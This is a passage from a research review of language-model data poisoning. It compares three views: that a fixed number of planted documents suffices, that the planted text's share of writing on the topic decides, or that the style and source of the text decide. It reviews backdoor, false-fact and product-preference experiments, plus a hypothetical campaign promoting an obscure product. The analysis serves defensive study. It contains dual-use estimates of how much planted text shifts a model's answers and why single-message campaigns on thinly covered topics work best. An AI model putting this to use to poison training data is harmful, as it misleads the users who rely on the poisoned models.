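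The gibberish backdoor failed with 100 documents and worked with 250, so it makes some sense to ask how many are enough. The company preferences show no such threshold. The smallest dose already moved them a little, and the next dose, ten times as large, added between 6.5 and 11.3 points, depending on the model, so how much text is enough depends on the size of the change being considered.

The 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues total 420,000 tokens, which on the same scale would fall between doses that produced results of 11.1 and 11.2 points. Graf and colleagues planted much shorter texts, perhaps 50 tokens each, so 250 of them would total only about 12,500 tokens, half the smallest dose they tried.

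### After instruction tuning

The last column of the table shows no such order. The remaining change was 5.5 points in the 65-million-parameter model after a dose of 260,000 tokens, and 1.5 points in the 709-million-parameter model after 284,000. At ten times those doses, the remaining changes were 7.4 and 2.7 points. The 1.3-billion-parameter model kept only 2 to 3 points at all three doses, although the largest was a hundred times the smallest.

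The same amount of planted text had less effect on the larger models, which is a serious problem for applying the fixed-number view to chatbots. Chance could explain some of the differences in this column, but it is unlikely to explain such a large drop in the largest model.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for their backdoor, which survived post-training better in larger models. One possible reason for the difference is that ordinary training conversations never contain the trigger, so they don't change what the model learned about it. A question about which of two companies is better, however, is worded like any other comparison question, and the tuning data probably contained many of those. No published experiment appears to have tested this explanation directly.

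### How far the company experiment reaches

The averages cover only three pairs of companies, and all six companies are famous. They are weak evidence of how much the result would vary from one subject to another, and no evidence about a product like the Brellin that hardly anyone has written about.

The planted text was also very repetitive. It consisted of 40 texts of about 50 tokens each, or 2,000 tokens in total, so the model was trained on each text about 130 times at a dose of 260,000 tokens and about 26,000 times at 52 million. The levelling-off near 20 points may therefore show only that the model had learned all it could from 40 short texts. The models scored between 71.5% and 73.9% for the promoted company at that level, which left room for a larger effect, so 52 million tokens of more varied praise might have raised the scores further.

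The models were also all small. The largest had a tenth of the parameters of the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, and commercial models are far larger than either. There is some evidence that large models are open to untriggered change. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) further trained Qwen3-32B, a finished model with 32 billion parameters, on invented reports in which most users of AI chatbots set out to exploit other people. The model's stated beliefs about users shifted, with no trigger in the question, even when these reports made up 1% of the training tokens. But 1% is ten times the largest share in the company experiment, and training a finished model is much shorter than pretraining. Kumar and colleagues also did not set out to test whether the number of documents or their share mattered.

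Finally, Graf and colleagues used about 40 tokens per parameter throughout, so model size and corpus size always rose together. Unlike Souly and colleagues, they did not train the same model on different amounts of clean text. The table therefore cannot show whether the extra clean text had no effect, or weakened the effect of the planted text while the extra parameters made up for it.

### A trigger has no competition

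The main objection to the fixed-number view is that a rare trigger, unlike most real subjects, has no competing evidence. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, the planted documents' share of the corpus fell more than twentyfold from the smallest models to the largest, but they still made up nearly all of the text containing the trigger.

So the experiment holds constant the planted text's share of all text on the topic, which is what matters on the rival view. Both views therefore predict that 250 documents will work equally well at every size, and the result can't be used to decide between them. This is an inference from the design. Souly and colleagues did not vary the amount of other text containing the trigger, so their results don't show what effect competing text would have had.

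For a real subject, the amount of competing text can grow with the corpus. Suppose the web has 1,000 genuine pages about a famous water filter for every 10 billion tokens of text. Then 250 planted pages would make up 20% of the pages about the filter in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, but only about 1% in a corpus of 260 billion. If the model's default answer depends on that share, the same 250 pages would have much less effect in the larger corpus. The number of genuine pages about the Brellin would stay at 20, so planted pages about it would keep their share.

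At the other extreme, planted text can compete with everything in the corpus. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the training tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative rise in perplexity was roughly

Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

where C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained. Larger models were more sensitive. Here the damage is to the model's prediction of text in general, and the corrupted share is the natural measure of the dose. The formula does not refute the fixed-number view, because the share and the number of corrupted tokens rise together when the length of training is fixed. It does show that an untriggered effect can depend on the dose quite differently from a backdoor, with damage that grows by degrees as the corrupted share rises.

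The company experiment is some evidence against the objection. The web has a great deal of text about Boeing and Airbus. If each corpus was a fair sample of the same web text, the 709-million-parameter model trained on about 11 times as much genuine text about them as the 65-million-parameter model did. The number of planted tokens was nearly the same, so their share of the text on the topic would have been about a tenth as large for the larger model. On a simple version of the share view, the effect should have been smaller in that model, but before instruction tuning it was not.

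Defenders of the share view can reply that the larger model learned more from each planted text, which made up for the dilution. The results of Hu and colleagues make that plausible. Or they can reply that most genuine text about the two companies did not compete with the planted text. The planted answers were about questions like whether cargo airlines should prefer Boeing to Airbus, which a news report about a late delivery of Boeing aircraft does not address. If so, there may be little competing evidence on a narrow enough question, even about a famous company. To choose between these replies, an experimenter would have to keep the model and the planted text the same and change only the amount of opposing text.

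## The view that the share of text on a topic decides

The idea that planted text has to outweigh the competing evidence grew out of research on what models know, in which nobody planted anything.

### Counting the documents behind a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, asked whether a model's chance of answering a trivia question depends on how many training documents bear on the answer. They used a program that recognises names to record which people, places and things each document in several large corpora mentions. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This method is crude. When they read one such document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something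 relevant, and about 40% were no use.

Despite this noise, accuracy clearly rose with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The questions about obscure things did not seem to be harder in themselves, since human annotators, who could read the background text, did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents.

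The content of the documents also mattered. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy no longer correlated with the number of documents mentioning the subject alone. So "text on the topic" has to mean text that bears on the question.

Such a correlation could have another cause, so Kandpal and colleagues ran a retraining test. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a filtered corpus of web pages. They then sampled 100 questions from each band of document counts, deleted every document relevant to them, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions that had few, because the first model had already got most of those wrong. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for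 30% fewer steps, which may explain part of the drop. Still, the test is good evidence that the model's knowledge comes from the documents themselves.

The BLOOM result suggests that the effect of adding a fixed number of documents may depend on how many a fact already has. Accuracy rose by about 30 points over three tenfold increases in the number of documents, an average of ten points for each. If the rise is roughly even, adding 250 documents would raise accuracy by about 14 points for a fact that has ten, but by only about a tenth of a point for a fact that has 10,000.

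### Later counts on open corpora

More recent work has repeated the counting on models whose whole training corpus is public. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. After 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the probability of recalling a fact had a correlation of 0.93 with the logarithm of its document count, where 1 would be a perfect straight line.

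Liu and colleagues also looked for the number of documents that best separates recalled facts from forgotten ones. For English, the best cut-off was 108 documents, which classified 82% of the facts correctly. But the model recalled roughly 80% of the English facts, so guessing "recalled" every time would do almost as well. The best cut-offs for other languages ranged from 12 documents in Spanish to 3,485 in Arabic, which suggests that no single number fits every language. The researchers also found that the model could recall some facts that were rare in another language because English text stated them often. If the share of text decides the model's answer, text in other languages must count towards that share, at least a little.

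Popularity is closer to what a company might want to influence. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in the 7.4 trillion tokens of pretraining data for two later OLMo models. They then asked the models which of two entities was more popular and ranked the entities from the answers. The rankings correlated with the counts at 0.74 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.80 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

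Among the rarest entities, the correlations fell to 0.28 and 0.31. Some of this drop is expected, since these entities all have low counts that differ less from one another. The correlations were higher for rare products than for the other kinds of rare entity, at 0.54 and 0.48. But popularity is an unusually favourable case for this view, because a model can reasonably infer that a thing is popular from how often its name appears. These results don't show that frequent praise makes a model call a filter good.

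If the share of text on a topic decides a model's default answer, a small amount of new text could change the answer on many subjects. *LMEnt* (2025) counts the hyperlinked mentions of entities in a training corpus of 3.6 billion tokens. About 13,000 entities have more than 1,000 linked mentions, while some 3.2 million, about three quarters of all entities with any, have between one and ten. A subject's coverage also seems to be similar across corpora. When Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by their number of relevant documents in five corpora, the rankings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. A public corpus can therefore give outsiders a rough idea of how little text a closed one has on the same subject.

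### From counts to shares

None of these studies counted text on the other side. They show that more documents in support of a fact make a model more likely to know it, which is not yet a claim about what happens when documents disagree. To get from a count to a share, defenders of this view need a rule for combining the two sides. The simplest is frequency matching, on which the model gives each claim a probability equal to its share of the text that answers the question:

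p = false / (true + false)

Here "false" is the number of documents that make the planted claim and "true" is the number that contradict it. The same reasoning gave the Brellin a 0.9 probability of being "reliable" when 90 of 100 sentences described it that way. It assumes that every document counts equally, the model has learned all of them, and no other text affects the answer.

Suppose someone plants 250 documents on each of three subjects.

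| Documents that oppose the planted claim | Predicted probability of the planted answer | Predicted log-likelihood preference for it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | +3.2 |
| 1,000 | 20% | −1.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | −6.0 |

These figures are an illustration. Nobody has established the rule as a law of how language models learn, and at least two of its assumptions are certainly false of real corpora. On the fixed-number view, 250 documents should have about the same effect in every row, whereas on the share view the model should usually give the planted answer in the first row, give it less than half the time in the second and almost never give it in the third. Under the rule, splitting the model's answers evenly always takes as many planted documents as there are opposing ones.

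### Do models match frequencies?

The most direct test comes from Krestnikov, who trained small models on correct and incorrect solutions to the same mathematical problems. When the incorrect solutions all followed one consistent false rule and made up half the text, frequency matching predicts that the correct solution will get 50% of the probability. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, it got between 49.3% and 50.7%. These results closely match the prediction, but they cover only one ratio of correct to incorrect solutions.

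Random errors gave a different result. Krestnikov trained an 86-million-parameter model on one correct solution per problem alongside one, two or four unrelated errors. If the share of text decided the answer, the correct solution would get 50%, 33.3% and 20% of the probability. It got 56.3%, 44.9% and 36.1%. Differences in length explain some of this excess, but with four errors it was still 11 points among solutions of equal length. The correct solution exceeded its share because the errors were inconsistent with one another. A campaign with a single message would not have this disadvantage, since it resembles the consistent false rule.

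When the consistent false rule was in the majority, the model mostly followed it, preferring the false solution on 72% of problems when false text made up 60% of the corpus and on 90% when false text made up 80%. These are pairwise scores rather than probabilities, so a model that matched the corpus frequencies perfectly would score 100% in both cases.

Text about related subjects can also distort a model's answer. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on two groups of statements with similar wording but different endings, such as "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". They made one group between 2 and 100 times as common as the other. When asked for the rarer ending, the models often gave the common one, and the error rate rose with the logarithm of the ratio. The two groups never contradicted each other, so a model that matched the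 frequencies in its training text perfectly would not have made these mistakes. Text about a better-known filter could affect the answer about the Brellin in the same way, even though none of it would count towards the share.

### Raising the share of false text

Churina and colleagues varied the share of false text about natural-language facts in continual pretraining, which is further next-token training of a finished model on new text. They trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The text covered 52 facts, such as the capital of France or the atomic number of gold, in the style of news reports, encyclopedia entries, forum posts, social media and academic prose. In separate runs, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of this text gave the false answer, and the rest gave the true one.

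The models gave the planted answer 5–9% of the time with a false share of 10%, and 27–33% of the time with a false share of 50%. With 90% or 100%, every model gave it more than 55% of the time, and the largest reached about 64%. These figures come from the paper's main text. The abstract, as revised in February 2026, says the 50% condition also flipped over 55% of responses, but the main text does not support this.

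In the 3-billion-parameter model at a false share of 10%, 8% of answers were planted, 64% were correct and 28% were neither. Of the answers that were either planted or correct, 11% were planted, close to the 10% that frequency matching predicts. But these percentages are taken over many facts, and a few facts that flipped completely would give the same total as a slight shift in all of them. Log-probabilities are more informative. Churina and colleagues report the average difference in log-probability between the first tokens of the true and false answers in that model, which can be compared with the difference that frequency matching predicts.

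| False share | Preference for the true answer if frequencies matched | Average preference measured |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +2.2 | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 0 | about −1.5 |
| 90% | −2.2 | about −4.5 |
| 100% | no lower limit | about −7.3 |

The predictions in the middle column are calculated from the rule and do not appear in the paper. The measured preference moves in the direction the rule predicts but is further from zero, as if the model gave extra weight to the more common version. At 50% it favours the falsehood, although on most readings of the figures the models still wrote the correct answer more often than the planted one. The preference also varies widely between facts, with standard deviations of roughly 3 to 6, so the averages can't show whether the rule holds for any single fact.

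A more basic problem with using this experiment to support the share view is that each run was about the same length, so the number of false texts rose along with their share. About 12,000 steps of four texts each, spread over 52 facts, comes to roughly 900 texts per fact. By this estimate, the models trained on about 90 false texts per fact in the 10% condition, 450 in the 50% condition and 800 in the 90% condition. The results therefore also fit the view that a few hundred documents are enough, since there was little effect at 90 texts and a substantial one at 450.

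The corpus also contained only text about the tested facts, so when 10% of the text on the topic was false, so was 10% of all the new training text. That is a far higher concentration than a web page could have in a normal corpus. Late in training, some models repeated the same phrase over and over when asked to explain an answer, which suggests that training on such narrow text had damaged them more generally.

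Two other findings fit poorly with a simple rule that the share of text decides. First, the models' preferences tended to stay the same for long stretches of training and then flip within a short span. Churina and colleagues take this as a sign that exposure has to pass some critical level, but it may partly be an effect of the scoring, which registers a change only when the preference crosses zero. Second, in the run with only false text, a visible shift came after about 1,000 steps. Churina and colleagues equate this with 100,000 tokens, but at their stated 1,024 tokens per step it would be about a million.

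The larger shift on concrete, high-frequency facts also fits this view poorly. If text from the original pretraining counts towards the share, well-known facts should have shifted least. They may have shifted more because the model's preference for them started out stronger and had more room to drop. The "high-frequency" label may also be unreliable, because Qwen's original corpus is not public and Churina and colleagues could not count how often each fact appeared in it.

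### Knowing a fact and holding on to it

Much of the support for the share view comes from studies of accuracy, but a model that reliably gets a fact right may still change its answer after training on text that contradicts it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued the training of eight models, the largest with 48 billion parameters, on text that included 1,000 false statements about each of several capital cities, such as that the capital of France is Berlin. Although few facts have more supporting documents than the true capitals, the models preferred the false ones in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests after this training.

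If we count every document from the models' original training, the false share was tiny, and frequency matching would predict almost no change. Counting only recent text, because continual pretraining puts the false statements last, would not explain why the number of statements mattered. All the added statements about each target capital were false, so the false share was the same with 500 statements per capital as with 1,000. Yet the two smallest models preferred the false capital every time with 1,000 statements, while with 500 each still preferred the true one in 15 of 33 cases.

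Changing a model's default answer may take a certain amount of contrary text as well as a certain share. A model may also need to be trained on a claim several times before it learns it, in which case a large share of very little text would have no effect. Even among claims the model has learned, the most common one does not always become the default answer. *Formality is Favored*, a 2024 study of conflicting biographies, found that models came to prefer whichever source agreed more often with the rest of the data, so a claim's influence can depend on how often its source agrees with other text as well as on how often the claim appears.

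The old knowledge had not disappeared either. Tian and Rizoiu asked each model a series of yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, such as whether the capital of France was among four named ones, and used a fixed procedure to pick a capital from the replies. One model with 9 billion parameters preferred the false capital in 99.6% of direct tests, but its yes-or-no replies led to the false capital 2.7% of the time and to the true one 96.1%. Frequency matching can't explain both results, because it assigns a single probability to each claim.

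## The view that the kind of text matters more than the amount

Frequency matching counts a newspaper report and an anonymous forum post as one document each. But a model might learn more from one than from the other, and then the number of documents on each side would be a poor guide to its default answer. We can allow for this by adding a weight to the rule:

p = (w × a) / (w × a + b)

Here a is the number of documents that make claim A, b is the number that make claim B, p is the probability the model gives claim A, and w is the number of B documents that one A document is worth. When w = 1, this is frequency matching again. If w could reach 50 or 100, the kind of text would often matter more than the amount, and a few well-chosen pages praising the Brellin could outweigh hundreds of complaints.

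The simplest way to estimate w is to train a model on equal numbers of documents for the two claims. The counts then cancel, leaving w = p / (1 − p).

### Newspapers against novels

*Formality is Favored* reports an experiment of this kind on 1,000 invented people. Each person had two biographies that disagreed on date and place of birth, university, major and employer. Five texts gave one version in one style, and five gave the other in a different style. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on all ten texts. They checked which version the model assigned a higher probability in short, plain statements. Each fact had only two versions, so the splitting error in pairwise scores does not arise.

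| Comparison | Statements on which the first style won |
|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% |
| Correct against poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media against novel | 50.2% |

The model favoured the formal styles over the informal ones by similar margins, and showed no preference within either pair of similar styles. It still favoured the newspaper version 64.8% of the time when the researchers rewrote the plain test statements in the style of a novel, so the preference is probably not just for training text that resembles the test statements.

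Results varied a good deal around these averages. In the comparison with novels, the newspaper version won on 80.1% of birth dates but only 55.0% of employers. With the rewritten test statements, its score on birth dates fell to 57.0%, while its score on majors rose from 63.7% to 83.5%, so part of each score seems to depend on how the test sentence fits the training text. Results also varied by model. In the comparison with social media, the newspaper version won 57.2% of the time in one Chinese model and 77.3% in Pythia-6.9B. Among Pythia models, the preference for the newspaper version grew with model size.

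If we treat these scores as probabilities, then in Llama 2 one newspaper report counts as much as about 1.8 passages from a novel, and in Pythia it counts as much as about 3.4 social media posts. The conversion is rough because the score measures how often a version wins, not by how much.

### Teaching a model to favour a source

*Formality is Favored* proposes that models favour newspapers because, during pretraining, claims in newspaper style agreed with the rest of the corpus more often than claims in novels did. On this account, the style became a sign that a claim was worth learning.

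To test this, the researchers invented two groups of newspapers and began each biography with "According to" and a newspaper's name. For some people, they added neutral texts that supported one group's version more often than the other's. For the rest, the model saw only one text from each group, so the amounts were equal. The researchers measured the model's preference only on this second set of people.

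The score on these people was close to 50% when both groups had received equal support elsewhere. When one group had received more support, the model favoured that group's version of facts that no other text confirmed. The effect also appeared when the sources differed only in whether a single newspaper's volume number was above or below 1,000. It took time to develop and levelled off at about the tenth pass through the data.

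The same method could remove or even reverse the preference for newspaper style. The preference disappeared when other text in the training data agreed equally often with newspapers and novels, and it reversed when other text agreed with the novels nine times out of ten.

These results make it harder to separate the kind of text from the amount. A style or source seems to get its weight partly from the amount of other text that agrees with it, across the whole corpus rather than on one topic. A website that publishes only praise for the Brellin would have no such record of agreement. But these results come from fine-tuning on synthetic biographies. The researchers could not afford to repeat the test in pretraining, where the preference is supposed to form.

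### Errors that agree with one another

Whether false answers follow a common pattern depends on the whole set of documents, unlike style, which can be judged from a single document. Krestnikov studied this by training small models on correct and incorrect mathematics. The work is a single-author preprint that has been heavily revised, so its numbers are provisional.

This view began as an idea about compression. A model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can predict every correct solution, but it has to memorise arbitrary mistakes one by one. Training should therefore favour the correct solution. But if one mistaken rule produces all the false solutions, the model can learn that rule about as easily as the true one, and the correct solution should lose its advantage.

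In the main comparison, as predicted, the 86-million-parameter model put 59.0% of the probability on the correct solution when the errors were random, and models of every size showed no preference for it when the errors followed one consistent false rule. On a second corpus, made with a different generator, the figure for random errors was 59.4%. Krestnikov also tested Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing every "France" with "Japan", every "Paris" with "Tokyo", and so on in half of them. The models scored the original paragraph above the altered one in 46% to 49% of pairs, which is close to chance.

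Compression does not explain these results well, though. Krestnikov tested it with a false rule for multiplication that added a number from a table to the right answer, and lengthened the table from one entry to 64. A longer table takes more memory, so the correct answer's share of the probability should have risen. In the 86-million-parameter model, it fell from 55.6% with one entry to 51.3% with 64. The 55.6% is also hard to explain, because a table with one entry is a single consistent rule, yet the correct answer still got more than half of the probability. Krestnikov has no full explanation for this exception.

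The preprint's current version withdraws three claims. One was that the preference for correct solutions grows with the complexity of the false system. Another was that models slightly favour a consistent false rule over the truth, which was the length effect described earlier. The last was that models of every size prefer correct solutions to random errors. On the main corpus, the three smaller models gave the correct solution less than half the probability, though part of that shortfall comes from a bias in the score for small models.

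Predictability remains a better candidate than compression. In a later experiment, each problem had about 17 possible false answers, and a visible digit in the problem determined which one appeared in the corpus. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters could learn this pattern, and they gave the correct answer 43% to 45% of the total, compared with 54% to 57% when the false answer was chosen at random. The correct answer still received a larger share than the particular false answer in the corpus, so the drop may reflect a loss of confidence more than a shift towards the false answer.

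By the formula, one correct solution counted as much as 1.3 to 1.8 solutions of equal length with random errors, depending on the number of errors per problem.

A campaign with a single message resembles the consistent rule, and Krestnikov warns that data cleaning that relies on errors being diverse would miss it. The parallel is imperfect because correct arithmetic follows from rules the model can learn elsewhere in the corpus, whereas nothing else in the corpus implies that the Brellin leaks. The truth about the leak may therefore lack even the small advantage that correct arithmetic had over random errors. Where honest buyers' complaints differ, any advantage for consistency would go to the campaign.

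### Both versions can remain in the model

When a model trained on two versions of a fact gives one of them, the other may be lost or may still be stored in the model. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, looked for the other version inside four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They continued the models' pretraining on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had a second biography that named a different university or employer. They also trained copies of the models without the second biographies.

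A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can estimate what it would predict if it stopped at any one of them. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the conflicted and clean models became more certain at the same pace through the middle layers. In about the last eight layers, the clean model settled on its answer, while the conflicted model became less certain as a competing answer gained probability. The conflict also appeared in the final layers of the other three models.

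Pham and colleagues then tried to make the models switch from the second version to the first. In cases where a model gave the second version, they identified the 30 attention heads (components that carry information from one position in the text to another) that contributed most to the first. Amplifying those heads produced the first version in 84% to 99% of cases, depending on the model, so it was still available in most of them. On a separate set of real-world facts, with counterfactual versions added, the same intervention worked in 48% to 78% of cases.

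The researchers suggest that separate circuits retrieve the two versions, and that the model gives whichever version the prompt activates more strongly. This could help explain why models that Tian and Rizoiu trained on false capitals named the false city in direct tests but mostly pointed to the true one in yes-or-no questions. If the researchers are right, a single w cannot describe a pair of claims, because the wording of the question also affects which one the model gives.

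The evidence on where the two versions are stored is weaker than the evidence that both remain. Pham and colleagues intervened only on attention, although earlier research had linked factual recall to the other main component of each layer. Their experiments show where the models resolve the conflict, which may not be where they store the facts. Their search was also fairly coarse, so it could have missed a shared circuit for handling conflicts.

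### Learning which sources are reliable

The two groups of invented newspapers disagreed about every person. A model might also learn from past disagreements how much to rely on a source's later statements, even when nothing contradicts them. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested this by fine-tuning the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia in two stages.

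In the first stage, the researchers replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases. The model trained on questions and answers about each alias, such as what "xyz" did for a living, and on statements of who the alias stood for. Each statement began with one of two random strings that served as the name of a source. Statements from one source always agreed with the answers, while statements from the other never did. For example, if a statement from the first source identified "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answer to the question about what "xyz" did for a living was "queen".

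The second stage contained only new statements about new aliases, with no questions, so nothing in it showed which source was right. The model still answered later questions about the new aliases better when the statement had come from the reliable source. The difference was small but held up over 20 seeds. It depended on the sources' records and disappeared when both had been right half of the time. When each source's record was 95% consistent, the model took up the reliable source's errors more than the unreliable source's correct statements. If the same thing happens in pretraining, a false claim on a well-regarded site could have more influence than a correction on a poorly regarded one.

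Krasheninnikov and colleagues found one result that complicates this account and that they could not explain. When they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on statements from a source it had not seen before than on statements from the reliable source. The model may have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to favour the reliable one, in which case it would not discount an unfamiliar source. The researchers also could not determine what causes the effect as a whole, and they tested it only on toy data.

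### Marking good sources in the training data

Developers can show where each training document came from by putting its web domain at the start. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied a simple version of this with invented biographies. One eighth of the training tokens came from useful biographies, whose facts each appeared 100 times. The rest were junk, drawn from the biographies of 100 million people, most of which appeared once or not at all. With this junk in the corpus, the useful knowledge the model could store for its size fell by as much as a factor of 20.

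Allen-Zhu and Li then put the same marker at the start of every useful biography. The loss fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, although nothing in the training text explained the marker. Without the marker, the loss was a factor of 3 when each useful fact appeared 300 times, and 1.5 when each appeared 600 times. In this setting, adding the marker helped roughly as much as repeating the useful facts three to six times as often, a larger effect than most of the style preferences.

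But "useful" here means repeated often enough to learn, whether or not it is true. None of the junk contradicted the useful biographies, and when Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the junk with highly repetitive text about 1,000 people, the new text did no harm. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn which sources contain learnable facts, but not that it can learn which sources are right. A site that repeated one false claim many times might also count as useful in this sense.

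Later studies used real web text. The method in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) places the domain name before each document for the first 90% of pretraining and omits it for the last 10%, so that the model also works on plain text. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model given full web addresses scored as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary model did after 100 billion. The scores were averages over nine tests, with five worked examples in the prompt. Labels for topic, format or overall quality made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores could help if they were detailed enough, but combining them with web addresses brought no further gain.

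These gains are in learning speed and general test scores. They make it plausible that models can use information about where a document came from, but they don't show which site's claim a model will adopt when two sites disagree. Developers can also favour a source by training on it repeatedly, which increases the amount of text rather than the weight given to it.

### Repetition against authority in the prompt

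The clearest comparison between the standing of a source and the number of times a claim appears comes from a study of prompts. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of short tables that disagreed on one fact about an invented person, place or product. They labelled the tables with invented sources of four types and measured how much the labels changed the probability of each answer.

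The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over named individuals and social media users. For 11 of the 13 models, both kinds of institution ranked above both kinds of individual.

Schuster and colleagues then set a government agency against social media users in three ways:

| What the prompt contained in support of the social media version | Average change in preference |
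|---|---|
| One table, attributed to two users | 6.2 points |
| The same table twice, attributed to one user | 30.0 points |
| The same table twice, attributed to two users | 33.9 points |

Adding a second user made little difference when the table appeared only once, and the models still preferred the government's version. When the table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to the social media version, even when both copies came from the same user. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect, but in most cases did not restore their original preference.

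This study did not directly test pretraining, because the models' parameters never changed. The prompt contained both versions, with their sources named, so the model could compare them as it answered. In pretraining, two conflicting documents may be billions of tokens apart, and the first can affect how the model learns from the second only through the changes it has already made to the parameters. A tendency to favour words that appear twice in a prompt is therefore not evidence that two training documents would outweigh one from a better source. The order of sources in a prompt can also matter when it should not. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found that Llama models gave much more credit to whichever source came first. The results do apply to chatbots that search the web, since retrieval puts competing pages into the prompt in much the same way.

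### What a weight can change

The training experiments give fairly small weights. In Llama 2, text in a formal style or with correct spelling counted about 1.4 to 1.8 times as much as the competing text. The largest style preference, in Pythia, was about 3.4 times. The marker had a larger effect, but it changed how much the model learned, not which of two claims it favoured. The table below applies weights of this size to 250 planted documents, using the formula from the start of the section.

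| Weight of one planted document | 10 opposing documents | 1,000 opposing documents | 100,000 opposing documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | 11% | 0.12% |
| 1 | 96% | 20% | 0.25% |
| 2 | 98% | 33% | 0.50% |
| 5 | 99% | 56% | 1.2% |

The number of opposing documents matters far more than the weight. A tenfold increase in the weight changes the more likely answer only in the middle column, where the two sides are within a factor of five of each other. On this evidence, the number of documents can plausibly outweigh their style on most subjects. This extrapolates from experiments with equal numbers of documents on each side, since none of them tested, say, five newspaper reports against 50 forum posts about the same fact. It also assumes that the weight stays the same as the numbers grow.

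Defenders of the view can reply that style is a narrow test of it. A document that mentions the Brellin without judging it carries almost no weight on whether the Brellin is any good, however well written the document is, and Kandpal and colleagues' counts support this point. Differences in relevance could matter far more than differences in style. But the share view also uses relevance to decide which documents to count, so evidence that relevance matters does little to distinguish the two views.

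Even if a text's style affects its weight, that would do little to protect an obscure product from planted text. If each of 250 planted forum comments about the Brellin had half the weight of one of its 20 genuine pages, the formula would still give the planted answer a probability of 86%.

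## Whether thinly covered topics are easier to move: the experiments

The 86% in that example comes from a formula that assumes a model's answer is easier to change on a subject with little training text. This assumption needs testing. An experimenter could plant the same amount of equally plausible text about well-covered and thinly covered subjects, then check whether the default answer moves further from the clean baseline on the thinly covered ones.

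The table shows what each view predicts for three topics with different amounts of text about them. A new product, like the Brellin on launch day, has none. A niche firm has a little, perhaps a few dozen pages, and a capital city has a great deal. The page counts in the table are invented.

| View | New product | Niche firm | Capital city |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number is enough | A few hundred documents work | The same few hundred work | The same few hundred work |
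| The share of text on the topic decides | A handful works, once the model has learned them | Planted pages must match a few dozen genuine ones | Planted pages must match hundreds of thousands |
| The kind of text decides | Style matters little, since nothing competes | Style and source can tip the answer | Only an enormous difference in weight could tip the answer |

Success on a new product can't show whether the fixed-number view or the share view is right, and neither can success with a backdoor trigger. The two views differ on how much text it would take to change the model's answer about the capital city, and on how that amount compares with the amount needed for the niche firm.

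### Nvidia and Lattice

Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, compared famous and obscure topics in ten pairs, each pair from a single field, such as the chip makers Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor. They ranked topics by Google searches and Wikipedia page views, which are only a rough guide to the amount of training text.

For each topic, the researchers collected Wikipedia pages and public articles and changed one date, place or name, leaving the rest true. For example, they moved Nvidia's founding from 1993 to 1990, or its headquarters from Santa Clara to Sacramento. They reworded the altered texts, turned them into question-and-answer pairs, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chatbot with 8 billion parameters, on up to 250 of these samples. Then they asked the model about the altered detail many times and measured how much the error rate had risen.

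With 200 samples, errors rose by 34.9 percentage points on the famous topics and 53.6 points on the obscure ones, a gap of about 19 points. The abstract gives the difference as 54.6%, which appears to be a relative figure. The model's general abilities barely changed. After 200 samples on famous topics, its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 68.3 to 67.6.

The measure counts any wrong answer as an error, so a model that had only become unsure of Lattice's founding year would score as badly as one that had learned the planted false year. However, if the model already made more mistakes on obscure topics, it had less room to get worse on them, and the true difference may be larger than the measured one.

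Peng and colleagues repeated the test with the planted samples mixed into clean Wikipedia text, at up to 99 parts clean to one part planted. At that dilution, errors rose by roughly 20 points or less on famous topics and 35 or less on obscure ones, but the gap between them remained. The weaker effect is slight evidence against the fixed-number view, because the number of planted samples had not changed. The test did not measure the effect of competing evidence, since the clean text was general and not chosen to contradict the planted details.

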